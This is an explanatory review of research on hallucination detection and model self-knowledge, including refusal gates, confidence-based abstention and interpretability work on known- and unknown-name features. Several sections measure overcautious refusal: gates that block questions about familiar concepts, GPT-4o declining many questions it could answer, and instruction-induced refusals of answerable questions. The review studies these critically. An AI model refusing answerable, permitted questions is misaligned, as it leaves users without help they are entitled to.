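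They had tried another concept-based method in their 2023 preprint. The model explained a concept, and the program then hid the concept's name in the request and measured how much the probabilities of the same explanation changed. They took a small change to mean that the name had little influence on the explanation. This method worked far worse than recovering the name from the explanation, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.72 on four models.

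With the human labels, SELF-FAMILIARITY's AUC on Vicuna fell from 0.927 to 0.892, which was still the highest of any method. The similarity of ten sampled answers correlated slightly better with the human marks than SELF-FAMILIARITY did (0.543 compared with 0.526), although Luo and colleagues claim that SELF-FAMILIARITY stood out on every measure.

### Which steps mattered?

The researchers also tested the method on Vicuna with parts removed or replaced, to see how much each contributed. The AUC fell from 0.927 to 0.918 when the program didn't rejoin the pieces of long names, and to 0.923 when it didn't filter out common words. The AUC was 0.926 when the program ordered concepts by their position in the prompt instead of by rarity. Luo and colleagues conclude that every step helps, but they give no margins of error, and differences of a few thousandths on 515 prompts could easily be chance.

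Replacing the weighted average with the lowest concept score reduced the AUC to 0.902 and accuracy from 0.868 to 0.808. Using only the rarest concept's score gave an AUC of 0.921 and barely changed accuracy.

Concept-7 is a poor test of how to combine concepts, though, because GPT-3.5 was instructed to write questions involving only one concept. Any other name the extraction step found was probably incidental. If the lowest score decides, such a name can block an answer about a concept the model knows. The drop in accuracy might not carry over to questions in which both concepts matter.

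A separate test skipped extraction and gave the method each concept by itself. Vicuna's AUC rose to 0.966 and Falcon's to 0.968, while Alpaca's fell slightly to 0.905. Extraction errors probably explain part of Vicuna's and Falcon's lower scores on full prompts. In this test, the request for an explanation also named the concept's field, which may have helped the models with ambiguous names.

### How many familiar concepts did the gate refuse?

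At its threshold, the gate can wrongly refuse a familiar concept or pass an unfamiliar one. AUC doesn't measure how often either error happens at that threshold, and Luo and colleagues don't report the two separately. Their figures for accuracy and F1, a measure of how well a method identifies one chosen class, are enough to reconstruct the counts for the single-concept test.

The calculation depends on which class F1 refers to. It must be the familiar class, although the researchers imply the opposite by treating perplexity's F1 of 0 on MPT as a failure to detect any hallucinatory prompt. An F1 of 0 means that a method never correctly identified a member of the chosen class. In the single-concept test, perplexity again had an F1 of 0 on MPT, with an accuracy of 0.617, so its 111 correct verdicts all concerned the other class. That leaves at most 69 of the 180 concepts for the class that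 F1 refers to. The researchers invented 74 of the concepts, so the unfamiliar class is too large to be that one. Perplexity classified every concept as unfamiliar, so it detected all the unfamiliar ones, but a gate using it would never have let the model answer.

Falcon's results lead to the same conclusion, with only 65 concepts left for the class that F1 refers to.

Other methods let every concept through, and their accuracy equals the share of concepts that are familiar. For Vicuna this was 0.478, or 86 of 180. If T is the number of familiar concepts that the gate passed and E is the total number of errors, then

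F1 = 2T / (2T + E).

SELF-FAMILIARITY's accuracy on Vicuna was 0.928, which means 13 errors. Its F1 was 0.921, which gives T = 76. The gate therefore refused 10 of the 86 familiar concepts, and the other 3 errors were unfamiliar concepts that it passed. The same calculation gives these counts for the other models:

| Model | Familiar concepts refused | Unfamiliar concepts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 10 of 86 (12%) | 3 of 94 (3%) |
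| Falcon-7B | 14 of 65 (22%) | 2 of 115 (2%) |
| MPT-7B | 3 of 69 (4%) | 13 of 111 (12%) |
| Alpaca-7B | 12 of 78 (15%) | 9 of 102 (9%) |

For Llama-2, no method treated all the concepts alike, so the published figures only narrow down how many errors were of each type. The gate made 22 errors, and at least 15 of them were refusals of familiar concepts.

Relabelling the concepts doesn't change which ones the gate passed, so both sets of labels should give the same total. With the human labels, Vicuna's gate refused 15 of 89 familiar concepts and passed 5 of 91 unfamiliar ones. That makes 79 concepts passed, the same total as with the other labels.

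Falcon and MPT had the same accuracy, 0.911, but their errors were different. Falcon's gate rejected more than a fifth of familiar concepts and nearly all unfamiliar ones. MPT's gate rarely rejected a familiar concept but let through about one in eight unfamiliar ones. The same rule set both thresholds, so an operator who applied it to a new model wouldn't know which type of error to expect more often.

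Both kinds of error were generally more common on full prompts. Vicuna's gate blocked 46 of 245 prompts about familiar concepts (19%) and let through 22 of 270 about unfamiliar ones (8%). MPT's gate blocked 26 of 198 familiar prompts (13%) and let through 51 of 317 unfamiliar ones (16%). Falcon's gate blocked 17% of familiar prompts, a slightly smaller share than before, but let through 9% of unfamiliar ones.

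The threshold rule also makes the other methods look worse than they are. On Llama-2, perplexity ranked full prompts almost as well as SELF-FAMILIARITY, but its accuracy was 0.526, compared with 0.835. A threshold better suited to perplexity would have narrowed that gap, so AUC compares the methods more fairly.

### Familiar does not mean true

The labels in Concept-7 record whether a model could explain a concept, not whether its answers to the 515 questions were true. If a model correctly guessed the answer to a yes-or-no question about a drug it didn't know, or admitted that it didn't know the drug, the prompt would still be labeled hallucinatory. A model might also answer a question about a familiar concept incorrectly. The results therefore don't show how many false answers the gate prevented, and some refusals of questions about familiar concepts may have blocked false answers.

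This matters more for models that often abstain without a gate. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asked six open models about more than 60,000 invented concepts and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The rate was 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B but only 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B. Under Concept-7's labelling rule, all of the Llama model's prompts in that test would count as hallucinatory, although the model abstained on more than nine in ten. A gate could prevent few additional hallucinations for that model, however well its scores separated familiar from unfamiliar names.

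A model that knows a name may still answer incorrectly. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models about 42 famous athletes. A strict grader accepted all five of the largest model's sampled answers for only 19 athletes, while a more lenient grader did so for 33.

The labels may also have favoured SELF-FAMILIARITY because GPT-4 assigned them by marking a model's explanation of the concept. SELF-FAMILIARITY scores how easily the model can recover the concept's name from the same kind of explanation, possibly the identical text. The marking instructions required details that a reader couldn't deduce from the name. A true but vague explanation would therefore get both a low mark and a low familiarity score, even if the model could have answered the user's question correctly. Labels based on the model's answers would have avoided this overlap.

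### Were the invented names too easy?

Invented names make up 41% of the test concepts and a much larger share of the unfamiliar ones. For Vicuna, 74 of the 94 unfamiliar concepts were invented and 20 were real. In real use, most unfamiliar concepts would be drugs, people and laws that exist but rarely appeared in the model's training data, so the test's success on those 20 matters more than its success on the invented ones.

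Luo and colleagues don't report separate results for invented names and real unfamiliar concepts, but the overall AUC limits how low the AUC for the real ones could be. If the scores separated invented names perfectly from familiar concepts, Vicuna's AUC of 0.966 on single concepts would imply an AUC of 0.84 for its 20 real unfamiliar concepts, and Alpaca's 0.905 would imply 0.65 for its 28. These are worst cases, and the true values may be much higher. The invented names could even have been harder to identify as unfamiliar, since a model may confuse an altered name with the real name it came from.

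Simple signals can sometimes distinguish invented names from real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) lists six ways to do this from inside a model. One uses only the size of the vector that the model looks up for a name's token before any layer processes it. This vector tends to be smaller for unknown names. Brzezinka found that the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUC of 0.68 for one tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and 0.61 for another, even though the names had been chosen to be roughly equal in length. Concept-7 has no comparable control, so name length may account for part of SELF-FAMILIARITY's success.

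The subject of a question can have a similar effect. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) examined predictors trained on labelled questions. On one dataset, Llama-3-8B got most questions right in some fields and most wrong in others, so a predictor could do well by recognising the field without detecting anything about what the model knew. SELF-FAMILIARITY doesn't train on labels, so it can't learn this shortcut. But its scores might still differ between fields, for example if drug names are harder to recover than the names of paintings. Results for each of the seven fields would have shown whether this mattered.

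Later studies offer some evidence that invented names are a reasonable substitute for obscure ones. Brzezinka compared famous names with invented names and with real but obscure ones, using measures of how concentrated a model's internal activity was. The better measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, and from obscure ones with an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts and on rare real ones, and concluded that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones.

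Neither study tested SELF-FAMILIARITY, and both groups took precautions that Luo and colleagues don't describe. Jung and Gonen searched a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens and removed any invented concept that appeared in it. They also had two people rate the remaining concepts. The invented technical terms seemed as plausible and specific as rare real ones, but the invented names of events, works and places seemed less specific. Even a perfectly realistic invented name couldn't represent the concepts that are probably hardest for a gate, which are real ones that a model half knows.

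The prompts in Concept-7 were also easier to process than many that users write, because each question spelled out the concept's name in full. Extracting the concept would be much harder if a prompt misspelled the name, used a nickname, or described the thing without naming it.

### General questions and computing cost

Luo and colleagues also tried 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset designed around popular misconceptions, using only Vicuna and the version of their method that needs a finished answer. That version had the highest AUC, which they take as evidence that the approach works more broadly. But their chart's scale ends at 0.65, so its AUC was apparently no higher than that, which gives little support for using the method on general questions.

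By the paper's estimate, SELF-FAMILIARITY generates at most 650 tokens, compared with 200 for methods that write one answer, 2,000 for those that write ten, and 15 for the direct question. The paper includes no breakdown of the 650, but a 200-token explanation plus 30 search paths of 15 tokens each adds up to that number.

If that is how they calculated it, the estimate of 650 tokens covers one concept. A prompt with three concepts would need up to 1,950, about as many as the methods that write ten answers. The estimate also leaves out the answer the user eventually sees and GPT-3.5's work in finding the concepts. For the methods that write one answer, the 200 tokens are that answer, so a one-concept prompt that passes the gate takes up to 850 tokens compared with their 200. The search can process its 30 paths in parallel, so the user's wait would grow proportionally less than the token count.

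As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a rerun of SELF-FAMILIARITY or a test of another method on Concept-7. The original experiments covered only models with 13 billion parameters or fewer and left out the strongest models of 2023, such as GPT-4.

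## Can a model simply be asked whether it knows?

SELF-FAMILIARITY generates hundreds of tokens to estimate whether a model knows a concept. The alternative that needs the least computation is to ask the model, which takes a one-word reply. A typical prompt, from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), begins "Do you know the answer to the following question?" and tells the model to return only "Yes" or "No". Another prompt in the same paper combines the check with the task, so the model either answers or returns "I don't know". With the first prompt, the operator sees the verdict before any answer exists and can decide whether to request one.

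On Concept-7, asking a model directly whether it knows a concept worked fairly well for one model and worse than guessing for another. The method is reliable only if the model has a usable internal estimate of what it knows and its "yes" or "no" follows that estimate. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately.

### Two probabilities from 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most experiments used models trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. The researchers defined two quantities, P(True) and P(IK).

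P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of each option. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and a poor guide to how often the answers were right. Adding 20 worked examples improved it, and on short-answer tasks, so did showing the model five of its own sampled answers. With these changes, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

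P(True) needs a finished answer, so it can only detect hallucinations after generation. It still compares well with other detectors, at least on small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Having the model evaluate its own answer gave the highest AUC, but only 0.688.

P(IK), short for "I know", involves no proposed answer. It is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it samples at temperature 1, so it equals 1 minus the risk that Miftakhova and Zaytsev defined four years later. To train a predictor of it, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small output to the model that gives one number at the last token of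 the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model to predict the labels. For that question, the loss is

−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the share of correct answers.

The researchers also tried training the model to reply in words to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" They hoped that a few examples in the prompt would help this version on new tasks, but set it aside after early experiments showed no major gains. The results for P(IK) therefore show what a trained predictor can do, not what an untrained model will say when asked.

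| Task | AUC after training on trivia only | AUC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The predictor partly carried over to new tasks, but even when it ranked questions well, its probabilities weren't always usable. On story completion, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly everything. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Requiring a P(IK) of at least 0.5 before answering suited trivia but would have caused many needless refusals on story completion.

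P(IK) also measures success, which can come without knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. A predictor may also learn how hard questions are in general without learning anything about the particular model. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes only somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that general difficulty accounts for much of the signal.

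Another experiment bears on the second condition, that a model uses its estimate. The researchers replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, with or without worked examples. The same model was well calibrated when it chose among concrete answers, so a model can have good estimates and still fail to act on them.

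### Do models act on their own confidence?

The Google DeepMind study *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) examined this question in later chat models. It tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and corrected it for overconfidence using 1,000 other questions. In a separate step, they measured verbal confidence by showing the model its answer and having it pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

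The second phase added a fifth option, to decline. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and advised the model to be safe rather than sorry. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. That confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's general difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia found related text. The researchers describe the decision with a soft threshold:

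P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T)/τ)),

where C is the model's confidence, T is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline, and τ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 0.77 and τ about 0.20. By this formula it would decline 73% of the time at a confidence of 0.57, and still 27% of the time at 0.97. The threshold was about 0.74 for DeepSeek, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma.

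But abstention isn't useful to the user just because it follows an internal threshold. The next table compares each model's wrong answers in the second phase with the number expected if it had declined the same share of questions at random. All figures are percentages of the 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Declined | Wrong answers given | Wrong answers expected with random declining |
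|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7 | 56.6 | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7 | 82.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 27.2 | 31.2 | 32.7 |

The published figures for Gemma conflict. Its reported coverage of 68.8% matches the other figures only if the wrong and declined shares are swapped, which would make the comparison 27.2 against 30.9.

GPT-4o cut its wrong answers from 36.3% to 13.4%, but it gave up more than half of its right answers in the process, and declining at random would have achieved most of the reduction. Its confidence scores contained more information than it used. On these questions, its corrected confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.746. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, using a strict cut-off to answer the same share of questions would have produced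 about 8% wrong answers instead of 13.4%. An operator who can read the probabilities may therefore do better by applying a threshold to them than by letting the model decide whether to answer.

### Raising and lowering confidence

The third phase tested whether confidence affects abstention or only correlates with it. Kumaran and colleagues intervened inside Gemma, the only one of the four models they steered. From the questions Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They computed a direction from the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this direction in the model's hidden states while it processed 500 other questions.

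Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something along this direction controls whether Gemma abstains.

The experiment is weaker evidence that confidence in the facts controls whether the model declines. The researchers chose the two groups by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the direction probably includes a general tendency to decline. They estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving confidence from the fifth option, which was to decline, to the real answers. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so moving probability away from the fifth option is almost the same as making the model decline less often. The second phase avoids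 this problem because it used confidence measured before the model was given the option to decline, but it found only a correlation.

Steering also changed how often Gemma answered much more than it changed how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. Its answers were right 59.2% of the time when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% of the time when it answered 93% of them.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence privately from 0 to 100 and answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but they didn't apply the numbers literally. When GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it was already declining half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. Raising the threshold by ten points improved the accuracy of its answers by only about one point.

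How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, it declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma decline every question at the highest threshold. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in the second phase. The finding that every model abstains based on its confidence therefore applies to models that abstain often enough to study, when given prompts that get them to abstain.

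### Stated confidence is a weak guide to truth

Verbal confidence, the closest of these measures to asking a model whether it knows, was the least accurate. Its AUC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for DeepSeek and 0.60 for Qwen, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the corrected probabilities. Yet it helped predict whether each model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. A model's stated confidence is therefore a better indicator of whether it will answer than of whether the answer will be right. Kumaran (2026) draws the same distinction in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

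These experiments didn't test a check on the question alone, because the model received four candidate answers before anyone measured its confidence. In Gemma, hidden states at the end of the question, before the options, didn't predict either kind of confidence. This is unsurprising because confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends partly on how plausible the wrong options are. For example, one question asked who received an engineering award in 2010 and offered "Golden Gate" as an option, which makes it easier than the same question asked by a user without options.

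The models also answered with a single number, without written reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether the same pattern holds for models that reason before answering, as many assistants now do.

### An instruction to abstain or an enforced gate?

An operator can also instruct the model to decline when it doesn't know, rather than ask for a separate verdict. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that state the rewards for answering and for abstaining, partly because common scoring rules reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability c of being right, answering earns c − 3(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.75. This gives the model a clear rule, but GPT-4o followed stated thresholds only loosely, so it is worth checking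 whether a model follows the rule.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with a gate that the model can't override. The gate isn't a check on the prompt alone, because it scores sampled answers. It computes

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

where A is the agreement among three sampled answers, P is the overlap between answers to the original and a reworded question, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied source text. It blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. A composite version blocks it if either the model declines or the gate objects.

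The main test had 50 questions in five groups of ten. One group could be answered from the supplied text. The other four groups had, respectively, no relevant text, two sources that disagreed, related text without the answer, and a demand for a confident answer to an unanswerable question. Hintsanen counted any answer as a hallucination if the model should have abstained.

| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
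|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Most of the reduction in hallucinations came from the instruction. Adding the gate did not change the overall results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and it prevented one more hallucination in 50 questions for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gate was weakest when sources disagreed. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so the gate let through seven of ten such answers.

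The instruction made each of the two newer models decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate blocked none. Hintsanen treats this as a typical weakness of instructions, but one refusal in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The composite makes the same needless refusal and takes about 22 model calls per question.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA with no source text. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even true ones the model had learned in training. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. The gate abstained on 98 to 100 questions for every model. Hintsanen presents this as a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on the model's ability.

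The formula suggests a simpler reason. Without source text, C is always 0, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2. Even when two of the three samples agree, the answers to the original and reworded questions must overlap by 68%. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100% on this test, so the result shows that the gate blocks answers when there is no source text, but not that it can tell what a model knows, as a zero-resource check must.

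### Questions about things that don't exist

Using invented names avoids one difficulty with these tests, because abstaining is then clearly right. Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1-8B nearly always abstained on invented names, while Gemma 3-12B usually didn't.

That result seems at odds with the DeepMind study, where a larger Llama 3.1 model almost never declined to answer. The models differ in size, but the tasks also differ. Jung and Gonen's questions contained an unfamiliar, invented name, while the DeepMind questions concerned real people and events and supplied four possible answers, one of them correct. A model may readily say that it doesn't recognize a name and still guess at an obscure fact about a familiar one. A good record on invented names is therefore weak evidence that its claims to know the answer are reliable for real ones.

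All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. An assistant in use in October 2026 may not behave like either Llama or Gemma.

### When can an operator rely on a "yes"?

To judge how far to rely on a model's "yes", an operator needs a measurement of how often the model is right after giving it. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 300 test questions and then answers 270 of them correctly. Its accuracy after a "yes" is 90%, with a margin of about three points either way. But if it also answers 88% correctly after a "no", the reply is nearly useless for deciding when to withhold an answer.

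In the DeepMind study, GPT-4o's choice to answer a question can be treated as a "yes" to whether it knows, and its choice to decline as a "no". It was right on 69% of the questions it chose to answer. If it gave the same answers to those questions in both phases, it had been right on about 60% of the ones it declined. Such a small gap justifies withholding answers only where a false answer does much more harm than a refusal.

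The measurement applies to one model, one wording and one kind of question. Gemma's response to a paraphrase and the trivia-trained predictor's failure on story completion both show how easily a threshold can stop working when the wording or task changes. If the operator can see token probabilities, the probability of "yes" is more useful than the word itself, because the operator can use test results to choose a threshold. Even then, the operator can't tell from a high average accuracy which "yes" replies rest on a popular misconception.

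## What inside a model marks a name as known or unknown?

A model's hidden states can differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, even when the model says it knows a name that rarely appeared in its training data. An operator who can read those states doesn't have to rely on the model's answer. Researchers have found such differences in several models and, by altering the states, have changed whether a model refuses to answer.

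### Splitting a hidden state into features

A hidden state is hard to interpret because each number in it usually plays a part in many unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If x is the hidden state, the autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σ aⱼdⱼ, summed over the features j.

Here dⱼ is a fixed direction (a list of numbers as long as x), aⱼ is how active feature j is on this token, and b is a constant. Training minimises

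(squared error of the approximation) + λ × (number of active features).

The first term keeps the approximation close to the original, and the second keeps the number of active features small. Nobody chooses the features in advance. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "unknown name", so the label is an interpretation that needs testing.

One test is steering, which the DeepMind researchers used on Gemma's confidence. Here it means adding a feature's direction to the hidden state with a chosen strength α:

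x_new = x + αd.

If setting a feature to a given strength makes the model refuse more often, the feature has some causal effect, at least at that strength. Researchers can also remove a direction from the model's weights, so that no layer's output has a component along it.

### Finding the features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied these tools to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had each model fill in attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

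They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name and measured how often each feature was active on known and unknown names. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would have a separation score of 0.75. To find features that worked for all four types of name, they ranked the features by their lowest score across the types. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

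The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, with scores in the smaller Gemma model levelling off at around layer 9 of 26. One feature in that model was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan", which is a famous name with one extra letter.

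The features might only reflect how predictable the tokens in a name are, since famous names contain more predictable sequences. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text and found correlations of at most 0.067 between a feature's activity and the token's probability. These low correlations are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because a feature that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. The known-name feature in the smaller Gemma model was active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that those tokens were nearly 0.9 standard deviations more probable than average. Predictability may therefore explain part of that feature's behaviour. The unknown-name feature in the same model showed no correlation.

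Under the sorting rule, a film counts as known if the model gets its genre and release date right, even if it gets the director wrong. The features separate names the model can recall something about from names it can recall nothing about. They don't necessarily show whether it can recall the fact a user wants.

### Making a model refuse or invent

The autoencoders came from base models, which only continue text. Ferrando and colleagues applied the features to the chat versions, which were trained further, partly on examples of declining to answer. They asked 100 questions about unknown names of each type and counted stock refusal phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to the information.

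Adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question, whatever the type of name. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Since the features came from the base model, these results suggest that chat training used an existing recognition signal.

Adding the known-name feature had a smaller effect, reducing refusals slightly in the smaller Gemma model. That model normally declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer once the researchers added the feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model. In Llama, adding the unknown-name feature increased refusals, but adding the known-name feature did not reduce them.

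In these interventions, the researchers added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, and the model's answers didn't change smoothly with steering strength. Without steering, the smaller Gemma model answered "Berlin, Germany" when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, described him as a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. Removing the direction is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal, because it doesn't push the hidden state as far from its usual range.

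The signal also affects how a model retrieves facts. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. In the smaller Gemma model, two of them pick up facts about a person from the end of the name, such as "Clippers" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for known names, so it probably makes facts harder to retrieve as well as making a refusal more likely.

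Ferrando and colleagues asked both Gemma models whether they were sure they knew a given name. The models leaned towards "yes" even for names they had failed on every attribute. Adding the known-name feature pushed them slightly further towards "yes", and adding the unknown-name feature to questions about known names pushed them towards "no". The recognition signal therefore influences the reply, but too weakly to overcome the general lean towards "yes", which helps to explain why direct questioning is unreliable.

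### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute model in which 30 million features replace part of the original's computation. For a given prompt, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened others in producing the reply. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested the graph's predictions by changing features in the real model.

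The name "Michael Batkin" is unknown to Haiku. When Haiku continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the chat, the word "sport" activated features that favoured naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger opposite effect. The chat format itself activated this group, which suggests that the features are active by default whenever a user asks something. The group was also activated by "unknown name" features, which likewise seem to become active for any name unless something suppresses them.

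For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known names and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about his name suppresses this default response, so it doesn't need to detect that he is unknown. Ferrando and colleagues had found separate features for known and unknown names, and the Haiku study suggests how the two are connected.

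Changing the features gave mostly the expected results. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

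Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that some of what the method shows may be an artefact of the tools. It also states flatly that refusal is Claude's default behaviour. A few hand-picked prompts cannot establish that, though they do show that such a circuit operates in at least some cases.

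### A familiar name without the fact

Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where this mechanism led to a hallucination. They asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-authored the Haiku study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

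None of the known-answer features identified in the Jordan prompt were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially weakened these known-answer features, Haiku eventually declined to answer. Karpathy's fame had helped suppress an appropriate refusal, and the model instead gave a plausible paper from the right field.

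Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects some awareness of what the model knows or only an estimate of what it is likely to know, based on how familiar the name is. The Karpathy case fits the second explanation better, because the signal should have stayed low if it tracked knowledge of his papers rather than his fame.

A model can also say "I don't know" when it does have the answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary research notes, Haiku was told to act as a preschool student and then asked for the square root of 27. It said it didn't know, but without the instruction it correctly answered 3√3. The graph showed that features for playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" response, as did a feature for problems that are hard to solve. When asked for the square root of 25 under the same instruction, Haiku did answer,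 and the difficulty feature was inactive.

In this single example, the activity of the "can't answer" features depends on the role the model is playing as well as on what it has learned. If a gate reads these features, an operator who gives the assistant an unusual persona would need to check whether the gate's threshold still works.

### A test in English and Arabic

An unreviewed report on an online forum describes similar steering on the base version of the smaller Gemma model. Its author found 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin, and added them to a prompt about Batkin's sport. Adding them at twice their normal activity raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most probable next word. Adding them at five times their normal activity lowered it to 1.6%.

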